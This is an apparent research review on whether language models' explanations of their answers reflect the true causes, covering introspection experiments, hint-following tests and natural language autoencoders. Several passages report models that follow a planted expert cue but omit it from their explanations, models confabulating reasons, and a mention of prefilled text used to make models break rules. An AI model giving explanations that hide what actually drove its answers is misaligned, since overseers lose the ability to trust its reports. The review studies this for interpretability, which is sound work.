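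Research on introspection, a model's ability to report its own internal states, has mostly found narrow mechanisms. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds no evidence of a general introspective system and suggests several narrow circuits, some of which may reuse mechanisms that serve other purposes. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* describes a similar separation in Anthropic's Claude, which uses unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence of broader mechanisms, since the components that detect an artificial disturbance in the activations also help the model report signals that arise naturally.

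Even a general introspective system would poorly match the strongest reading of the interpreter, because it would give the model access to the causes of its behavior, which such an interpreter is supposed to lack. A better candidate would be a component whose removal left the model able to report its internal states but unable to come up with plausible reasons for what it had written.

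## Experiments on whether a model's explanation draws on the cause of its answer

A language model's explanation could draw on the cause of its answer even if the model has no dedicated system for generating explanations. To test whether it does, researchers need to know what actually caused the answer, as P.S.'s experimenters did. In language models, researchers have traced the computation that produced an answer, altered the activations that preceded it, and added a sentence to the prompt that changes the answer.

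### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, can add 36 and 59 correctly. When researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model had reached the answer in a different way.

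The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which had to be 5 because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model had apparently memorized such one-digit sums, as most people do. It then combined the two results by choosing 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so it didn't need to carry.

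These routes are hard to see in the network because a single neuron usually serves several unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, using a method described in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. The substitute contains 30 million features, which are units that are rarely active and often represent a single recognizable thing. They used it to draw a graph of the features that led to "95". To find out what each feature did, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when it was active. For example, a feature that responds to last digits becomes active at intervals of ten.

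The substitute only approximates the original model, so a graph of this kind is a hypothesis about the original. The researchers tested such hypotheses by altering features in the original and checking whether its output changed as the graph predicted. One test involved the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit.

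Other researchers have found models adding in ways that aren't taught in school. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that represents numbers on several circles and does a separate calculation on each. For 6 + 8, it works out the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10.

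Haiku's explanation was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Barez and colleagues treat the explanation as incomplete rather than false. That seems generous, because it also mentions carrying a 1, which doesn't appear in the graph. But the graph is incomplete too. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

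A more important limitation is that the researchers traced how the model produced its answer, but not how it produced its explanation. This showed that the model misdescribed its method, but not what the explanation was based on. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. If so, it would mention carrying no matter who had done the sum. But the explanation might still have drawn on some of the features that produced 95, such as the one for 6 and 9. To find out, a researcher would have to alter those features and see whether the explanation changed too.

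### Putting a word in the model's mouth

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey, who also led the addition study, altered a model's earlier activations. Lindsey gave Claude models a short sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word they thought of when they read it. Lindsey had already filled in the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", so that the model seemed to have said it. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model usually answered that it was an accident.

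A model can give this answer without causal access, because anyone who reads the conversation can see that "bread" has little to do with a crooked painting.

In the crucial trials, Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. Lindsey obtained the pattern for this concept by recording the activations just before the model responded to a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average for 100 other words. Adding the pattern made the model more likely to answer that it had meant to say "bread". The conversation's text was unchanged, so someone reading it would have had no reason to change their mind about whether the model had meant to say the word.

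Lindsey ran the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Inserting the matching concept made the model accept the word more often than inserting a randomly chosen concept did, so the effect didn't come just from disturbing the activations. Inserting the matching concept later, while the model was processing the question of whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the inserted concept had overwritten it.

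The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and weaker in many of the others. It also depended on the layer where Lindsey inserted the concept. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest in a layer slightly past the middle of the network. Inserting the concept two-thirds of the way through had no effect, although that layer worked best in Lindsey's other experiments on introspection.

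### How this compares with the shovel trial

This experiment is the closest of those on language models to the shovel trial. In both, the experimenter knows what produced an action and asks a different system to explain it. That system has access to the action itself, since P.S.'s left hemisphere could see his hand on the shovel and the model could process the word "bread" in its reply.

But no part of the model chose "bread", so its denial of the word was correct, whereas P.S.'s right hemisphere chose the shovel for a good reason. The nearest human equivalent would be for the experimenter to move P.S.'s hand to a card.

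The experiments also differ in that surgery had cut the link between P.S.'s hemispheres, while the link between the model's earlier activations and its later report was intact. Lindsey sent false information through this link by changing the activations. The model's mistaken report is evidence of causal access, because changing the activations could not have changed the report unless the report depended on them.

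That access did not extend to why the word had come to mind. When a model accepted the word, it sometimes gave a reason for it, but these explanations were confabulations, since the real reason was that Lindsey had inserted the concept. The people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected were confabulating in the same way. In one example, the model confidently gave a plausible explanation. In another, its explanation for "bread" was so odd that the model withdrew it and decided the word had been a mistake. P.S. apparently had no such doubts about the chicken shed, though one withdrawal is little evidence of how often models check what they write.

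It is also unclear what the model relied on when it accepted the word. It may have stored a prediction of its next word and later compared "bread" with that prediction. Lindsey thinks a circuit for this could be useful, because people sometimes put words into a model's replies to make it break its rules. Or the inserted concept may have changed how the model represented the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural response when the model considered the question again. The copying test checks only whether the sentence's words survived, not their meaning. Activations from before the word influenced the report under both explanations, but only under the first would the model be drawing on something like an intention.

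To help separate these possibilities, Lindsey could tell the model that another person read the sentence and said "bread", then ask whether that person meant to say it. If inserting the concept made the model as likely to answer yes about that person as about itself, the insertion probably changed how the model interpreted the sentence rather than the model's record of its own intention.

The wording of the question also matters, as it may have with P.S. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted text into Claude Opus 4.5's earlier replies and asked about it in several ways. In every condition they tested, the model detected less of the text when they asked whether it had written every word than when they named the technique. A model's failure to disown a word may therefore reflect how it interpreted the question.

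### Noticing a concept without naming it

In another experiment in the same study, Lindsey told models that a researcher might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to notice one. The rate was similar, 18 per cent of 50 trials, when Lindsey invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it noticed nothing. This counts against the idea that the model said yes only to get a chance to mention the concept.

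The model still failed in most trials. Sometimes it said it noticed nothing, but the concept affected its wording. In one trial with the concept of the ocean, for example, it denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey inserted "dust" too strongly, the model described a speck of dust as though it were really there, rather like the patient N.G., who tasted garlic after her right hemisphere saw an onion. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

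Later studies confirm that models can detect insertions, but also show that their reports may draw on very little information. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found no false alarms, and found that models detected insertions best when playing the assistant role they learn after their initial training. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models. These models could often detect that something was unusual but not identify it, and they named common, concrete concepts instead. Such a guess is a confabulation based on a real signal. Split-brain patients can similarly report that something appeared on their left without being able to identify it.

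A model can also contain more information than it reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. By default the model denied the insertion, but the predictions of its intermediate layers showed clear signs that it had detected it. These signs faded in the last few layers. After the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

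False alarms rose only slightly, so the document probably didn't just make the model readier to say yes. The model's guesses about which of nine concepts the researchers had inserted also became more informative, conveying 1.05 bits instead of 0.61. Perfectly identifying nine equally likely concepts would convey about 3.2 bits, so the guesses still conveyed only about a third of the available information. These results suggest that a model's written denial is poor evidence that the information is missing from its activations.

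### An expert's wrong answer

Inserted concepts are artificial, and a model never meets them in ordinary use. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied a more familiar kind of cause, a sentence in the prompt. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with the cue "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Eftekharizadeh also ran every question without the cue and measured its effect as

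P(answer is X with the cue) − P(answer is X without it).

The subtraction matters because the three main models chose the same wrong option about 22 per cent of the time even without the cue. After each question, the model had to complete the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights, so all four are small by current standards.

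| Model | Increase in choosing the wrong option | Explanations that credited the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

The cue raised the rate of the wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three of the four models, and had a much smaller effect on Llama-3.2-1B. Explanations credited the cue at most 1.8 per cent of the time in every model except Qwen3-8B, which mentioned it more often.

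Eftekharizadeh counted the explanations that mentioned the expert by using a program to search for mentions, and a person read every match to remove false ones. Three broader searches of the remaining explanations found only eight mentions that the program had missed among 8,464 explanations. In seven of these, the explanation had reached its length limit just before the relevant noun.

However, the wording of the question probably lowered the numbers, because it presupposes that the model chose X. Eftekharizadeh asked it even when the model would have picked another option despite the cue, so on those trials the model had to justify an answer it hadn't given, as in Lindsey's experiment. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7 per cent of its explanations when it hadn't followed the cue, but in only 3.1 per cent when it had. Much of its higher total therefore came from questions where it hadn't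 followed the expert's cue.

Larger models have done somewhat better on a related test. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an inserted hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent, but those figures concern reasoning the models wrote before answering. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that such tests can make models look less faithful than they are.

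Behaviour alone can show that the cue changed the answer and that the explanation left it out, but not whether the cue influenced the explanation. If a model defends a wrong option with an argument about the question, it may have built the argument from the option alone, or the expert's opinion may have shaped the argument without appearing in it. The text could be identical in both cases. An explanation that mentions the expert would be ambiguous too, because an onlooker could also mention the expert. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to change something inside the model while keeping the answer fixed.

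### Attribution, transport and recovery

Researchers usually look for three signs that a model uses some piece of information. Eftekharizadeh tested all three and argues that each can appear even when the model isn't using the information, so each needs its own control.

Attribution means disabling or replacing components one at a time to see which matter most. If a few components account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation, they might carry information about the cue, but they might also matter for writing any fluent text. The control is a random set of components of the same kind from the same layers. In a preliminary test with a different cue, the method worked well on answers. There, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as the random set. On explanations, the ratio was 2.42 for one group of questions but 1.85 for another, below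 the required minimum of 2.

Transport means copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. If the explanation changes, the copied activations may have carried the cue. But activations from almost any other run can disturb a computation, so a control copies them from a run in which the expert named a different option. On a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue in the prompt, activations with the original cue moved the explanation by 0.194, and those with the other cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect was therefore unrelated to which option the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh traced it to a misalignment between the two texts. After the misalignment was corrected, the difference between the cues was −0.0017, with a margin of error that still allowed a real effect of about 2 per cent.

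Recovery means finding a pattern in the activations from which a researcher can read off the cue. Eftekharizadeh modelled the activations h at one position as

h = α + β + ε,

where α depends on the question, β on the option the expert names, and ε is whatever remains. If the same question is run with the expert naming X and then X′, α cancels when we subtract one run from the other. The difference is

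β(X′) − β(X) + ε.

Eftekharizadeh combined many questions to estimate β for each option, which gave a direction in the activations from one option to the other. On new questions, these estimates accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in the differences, so the cue was easy to recover.

Researchers can recover information from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. The cue is a sentence in the prompt, so its words leave traces in the early layers whether or not anything later depends on them. Eftekharizadeh therefore erased the activations' component along the recovered direction, or replaced it with the value from the run with the other cue, and measured how much the probabilities for the explanation's first word changed while the answer stayed the same.

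### Scrambling the labels

Eftekharizadeh used two controls for recovery. One was a random direction with the same general statistics as the model's activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure, but with scrambled labels for which option the expert named, so it carried no information about the cue. Before looking at the final results, Eftekharizadeh decided that the recovered direction would pass only if it had a measurable effect, the control reproduced clearly less than half of that effect, and the control's own effect was close to zero on the scale from 0 to 1.

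In two of the three main models, the recovered direction had little chance of passing the test. Erasing or replacing it had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing it changed the explanation about 0.01 per cent as much as changing the cue did.

The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction moved the explanation 0.28 per cent as much as changing the cue did. This was reliably more than the effect of the random direction. But the scrambled direction, which had no information about which option the expert had named, reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The edits were about the same size, so a larger disturbance doesn't explain this. A researcher who had used only the random direction as a control might have concluded that the explanation used the cue.

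In two of the three runs, the recovered direction had a measurably larger effect than the scrambled one, so a small part of its effect may have been specific to the cue. Scrambling the labels also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared, so the control wasn't perfectly matched.

Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested after the others, passed in one respect, since the scrambled direction had only 16 to 23 per cent of the recovered direction's effect on the explanation. But replacing the recovered direction changed the explanation only about 0.05 per cent as much as changing the cue did, and erasing it had no measurable effect.

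The first of two reasons for caution about this pass is that the edits to the recovered direction were roughly three times as large as those to the scrambled one and twelve times as large as those to the random one. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, an equal edit to the scrambled direction would have reproduced between 40 and 65 per cent of the effect. That range includes the 50 per cent limit, so the model might not have passed with equal edits.

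Second, changing the expert's choice from X to X′ also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain. The explanation might have depended on whether the expert agreed, rather than on which option the expert chose. Eftekharizadeh counted the result as a pass because it met the rule, but does not treat it as proof of causal access.

### Why a failed test leaves access open

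Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access is "not established" for the three main models, but their explanations may still have it. The recovery test changed one direction at one position, the end of the original question. The sentence about the expert remained in the prompt, and later positions could still draw on it directly through attention, much as split-brain surgery may leave some routes between the hemispheres open.

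Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which was the second or third in every model. These layers are close to where the words enter the network, and the explanation may use the information in a different form in much later layers. The edits were too weak to affect what the models wrote. In the first of three runs, between 97 and 99.6 per cent of the measurements of the full text were exactly zero, depending on the model, because the edits rarely changed the most likely next word.

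Results on written reasoning also suggest that a single route can carry only part of a cue's influence. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) describes replacing activations in two models with those from runs in which a suggestion in the prompt was different or absent. Replacing them at both the question and the filler words in the response recovered 16.2 per cent of the suggestion's influence in one model and 19.3 per cent in the other. An edit at only one position would therefore probably miss most of the influence.

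Eftekharizadeh's standard also applies to Lindsey's experiment. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), whom Eftekharizadeh cites, found that earlier evidence for introspection failed when they compared it with what the input text alone could predict. The inserted-word result avoids that problem because the text was the same whether or not Lindsey inserted the concept. Inserting a random concept also showed that the effect depended on which concept Lindsey used, much as copying activations with a different cue did for the cue. The evidence for causal access is therefore stronger when a model answers a yes-or-no question about an artificial signal than when it writes a reason for an answer that had an ordinary cause. Training may narrow this gap. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), after models had learned to explain themselves, changes to the activations that shifted an answer tended to shift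 the explanation in the same direction.

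## Models trained or built to explain internal activity

Researchers can also train one model to describe another's activations. Because they choose what the describing model receives, they can find the source of its mistakes more easily than in the case of P.S., where nobody knows exactly what reached the left hemisphere.

### From activations to English and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used to check new models before releasing them. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is the activation at a single token and layer, and the code is a few short passages of English.

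Its two parts both begin as copies of the target, the model whose activations they will describe. The first part, the verbalizer, receives a fixed request for a description, with the activation inserted where a word would normally go. It does not see the text that the target was processing. The second part, the reconstructor, reads the description and tries to turn it back into the original activation. The researchers measure its success as

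1 − (squared error of the reconstruction ÷ squared error of always guessing the average activation),

with both errors averaged over many activations. If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction gave an error of 3, the score would be 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The two parts train together, so the reconstructor learns to get closer to the original activation while the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that help it do so. The verbalizer receives no labels for what an activation means and no reward for describing that meaning correctly.

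This training doesn't work from scratch, because a model writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text, without the activations, and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" where each one stopped. For example, one snippet of Korean history stopped at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude wrote that the next words had to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer first learned to produce such guesses from the activations, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. The joint training then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

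### What the descriptions get right and wrong

Editing the descriptions provides the best evidence that they capture something the target uses. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit, and Claude went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations, which changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

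The same description also mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false details were common and stayed about as common throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

P.S.'s left hemisphere could see the cards and his hand, but apparently not the snow scene that led to his choice. The verbalizer is in almost the reverse position, because it receives part of the target's internal state but not the question or the answer. It still fills gaps with plausible details, so a false detail in an explanation does not by itself show that the explainer lacked access to the cause.

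The verbalizer is a dedicated system in the sense that deleting it would not change the target's answers, but the same is true of any outside instrument. More interestingly, it started as a general language model and became specialized through training. Explaining might have become specialized in people in a similar way, if it began as part of language.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

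In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation, not that the description is true. For example, the verbalizer might write that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the list of words alone. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction.

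P.S.'s remark about the shovel would do well on such a test. Someone who heard only that you clean out a chicken shed with a shovel could make a good guess that his left hemisphere had seen a claw, a chicken and a shovel. The remark is a good guide to that hemisphere's state, but it is wrong about why his hand moved.

Šekrst and Geld present no new experiments, but they reinterpret one in which the developers deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. A score that rewarded closeness to the text would produce both results. Rewarding truth would explain only the first, because all false claims should then be treated alike. The developers also tested only claims about the text, not claims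 about what the model was doing with it.

This argument is convincing that the score can't establish that an explanation is correct, but it doesn't show that the explanations are usually wrong. If an activation contains a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", mentioning the plan should help to reconstruct it, and the edited couplet suggests that this sometimes happens. Šekrst and Geld accept that edits can change the reconstruction, but say that only the later change in the model's behaviour shows what the state does. They propose testing this routinely by editing the part of a description that states a purpose, seeing whether the reconstruction changes, and, if it does, using the difference to steer the model.

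Šekrst and Geld also retell the shovel trial, then describe the verbalizer as "this picture constructed as a machine". "This picture" refers most directly to the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that we learn our own beliefs and intentions by interpreting ourselves much as we interpret other people. His view is close to the strongest reading of Gazzaniga's interpreter, in which people explain their actions from outside evidence. Šekrst and Geld think the verbalizer fits Carruthers's view because it learned to write from one model's guesses about what another was thinking.

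The comparison fits the first stage of training, when the verbalizer learned to talk about such states much as an outside interpreter would, but it is weaker for the second. Carruthers's interpreter has to work from behaviour and sensory cues, while the verbalizer receives the activation itself and, in the second stage, learns from how well its descriptions preserve it.

### Testing descriptions against known causes

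The developers had already conceded much of this, advising readers to look for themes, treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Anthropic's public announcement is bolder and includes a section on understanding what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are least available in the cases where people most want the tool, such as when a model may have a hidden aim.

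Two studies involving the method's developers bear on the dispute, though neither is a reply to the critique. The first, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), came out in August, two months before the critique. It tested whether the descriptions help someone predict what would change a model's behaviour. Three of the four researchers had worked on the original method.

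In one of their cases, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of computer code. The function randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. This shows that the misleading names were a cause of the mistake, without relying on Gemma's own explanation.

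The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Claude did no better with the verbalizer's descriptions than with the transcript alone. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, its score was 0.012 lower with the descriptions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour. But for edits that did change the behaviour, they presented one as the cause of the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

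Karvonen and colleagues also tried something like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. They gave two older Claude models summaries of four puzzling behaviours, which the original study had explained with the help of verbalizer descriptions, and asked them to guess the cause of each. The right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. The verbalizer may still have helped the developers choose among possible causes, but they could probably have thought of these causes without it.

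These results support the critique's distinction between identifying a state and explaining what it does. They don't show whether the activations lack the causal information or the verbalizer fails to extract it. Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the extraction in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026). Mossing had worked on the original system.

Their most relevant test used Qwen3-8B, a small model made by Alibaba. In 30 multiple-choice questions, a black square marked the correct option, and in the 31st it marked a wrong one. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the misleading square and asked again. The square had caused the mistake if Qwen then answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer. Another model had to tell the two cases apart by reading a description of Qwen's activation at the square.

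Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from many layers and earlier positions, and ended its training with a short phase rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. The verbalizer then made fewer false claims about the text, but its descriptions were no better at revealing whether the square had caused the mistake. Descriptions can therefore become more accurate about what a model read without becoming more informative about why it gave its answer.

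They also found that better reconstruction does not always make the descriptions more useful. Learning to reconstruct made the descriptions more informative at first, and all their tests improved during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about when a text was written and which method Qwen had used on a mathematics problem. This is the most direct experimental support for Šekrst and Geld's argument.

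A smaller result also fits it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave verbalizers activations combined by arithmetic, as in the analogy "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the result, which would be "queen" here, and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, so they identified the result of the calculation better than its steps.

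The descriptions can still contain information missing from the target model's answers. Qwen was generally better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's text. It therefore didn't simply lack the information when it failed to name the language when asked directly. Similarly, a split-brain patient may be unable to name something that the right hemisphere has recognized.

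### Training a model to report how it chooses

A model can also learn to explain itself in an ordinary conversation. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between pairs of flats that differed in five features, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight from −100 to 100 and showed the models 50 choices that followed from each character's weights, but never showed them the weights.

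The researchers then inferred the models' learned weights from new choices, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each feature. For GPT-4o, the learned and reported weights had a correlation of 0.54. Reports from the original GPT-4o, without the training, had a correlation of only 0.10 with the same learned weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

Next, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o's correlation rose to 0.74, so its reports accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in the learned weights, up from 29 per cent. The smaller model's correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.75. Both models also became better at reporting preferences the researchers had not trained into them. For 100 new characters, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

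These models can't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because the choices were in other conversations. In this respect they did something P.S. could not have done by watching his hand. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning to choose in a certain way might also have taught the models to describe themselves in that way, without any process that draws on what drives the choices. Atkinson and colleagues later found that accurate reports shared more of their machinery with choices, which is some evidence that reports and choices are not completely separate.

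The study also had no second explainer to compare with GPT-4o. Because the weights were random, they could not be guessed from what people usually like, but an outside observer could infer them from the choices. The researchers' own statistical method estimated them from the choices alone. For the untrained preferences, even common sense could have helped, because GPT-4o's choices for a character may reflect what most people like. A second model with the same training could have shown how much of the accuracy depended on being GPT-4o.

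### A model against an outside explainer

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues trained several models to explain a target model, including a copy of the target. Better explanations from the copy would suggest that it has access to information the other models lack, while a tie would not.

The explainers had three tasks. In the first, they received one of the target's features, or a whole activation, in place of a word and described what makes it respond. In the second, they predicted what the target would say if the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a different sentence. In the third, they predicted how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". Scores are out of 100.

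| Task | Target | The target itself | Other explainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | Llama-3-8B 77.0; Llama-3.1-70B 74.1; Qwen3-8B 70.3 |
| Describe a whole activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | Llama-3-8B 49.3; Llama-3.1-70B 33.8; Qwen3-8B 21.1 |
| Predict the effect of replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | Llama-3.1-8B 54.1 |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | Llama-3.1-8B 58.1 |

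The target model explained itself better than most of the other models explained it, including one with almost nine times as many weights. Qwen needed training to explain itself. Without it, the model predicted the effect of removing a hint exactly right only 8.9 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access, but one other model, the closely related Llama-3-8B, described Llama-3.1-8B's features and activations about as accurately as Llama-3.1-8B did. Accuracy seems to depend on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. In support of this, the larger Llama model's score for whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first taught it to convert the target's activations into something like its own. Blasi Núñez and colleagues likewise found that an autoencoder still works on lightly retrained versions of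 its target, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model.

This evidence suggests that a model is good at reading its own activations because they are in a familiar format. A sibling model can share this advantage. Reading activations also differs from knowing why one has just given an answer, because in these tasks the researchers supplied the activation to the explainer.

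### Access or shared habits

The hint task has a different problem. The copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by working out its own answer, which will usually match because the two have nearly the same weights. Llama can do the same, but its answer will often differ from Qwen's. If two models agreed on 70 per cent of questions, this method alone would give each an advantage of about 30 percentage points in predicting itself. Qwen's 25-point lead could therefore come from the copy's tendency to answer as Qwen does, without any record of how the hint affected Qwen's earlier answer.

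The same doubt applies to an earlier result that Plunkett and colleagues describe, Felix Binder and colleagues' 2024 finding that models could predict their own responses better than other models could. A model could do this by silently working out its response and then reporting some property of it. Similarly, an identical twin might predict which card P.S. would choose after seeing snow without knowing anything about what had happened in P.S.'s brain.

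Access to a cause is hard to distinguish from shared habits when the cause is itself a habit stored in the weights. A model that always prefers flats with high ceilings may use that preference both to choose a flat and to predict its choice, so the prediction depends on the real cause. But when the cause lies in one particular conversation, a model can share all the target's habits and still lack information about what happened.

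Researchers can separate the two by changing the activations behind an answer without changing the text, as Lindsey did by inserting the concept of bread. The comparison between self and other can't separate them by itself.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated that comparison in 2026 with the varied behaviours they had collected. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. In both cases, the other model predicted the behaviour as well as the model itself did.

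Li and colleagues used almost the same pair for the hint task, with the original Llama-3.1-8B instead of the Instruct version, so the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. Qwen can easily predict which of four letters it would choose. Predicting how often a behaviour would appear in a long response is much harder, especially from a short description of an edit. If the earlier advantage came from shared habits, it should shrink on tasks like this, and it did.

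Equal performance means that an outside interpreter could have made equally good predictions. Claude Opus 4.8, which wasn't trained for the task and saw only the transcripts, did about as well as the models trained to predict themselves. Equal performance doesn't prove that a model lacks access to its internal information, though. Both trained explainers may have learned the same general rules because these were easier to learn than how to use the target's internal information.

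The researchers also trained models to give full explanations of their behaviour. On questions with hints, a large Qwen model's accuracy at identifying the hint's influence rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the small model's did not improve. On the more varied behaviours, the trained explanations helped weaker models predict what an edit would do but misled stronger ones. The explanations included confident claims that specific changes would alter the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.
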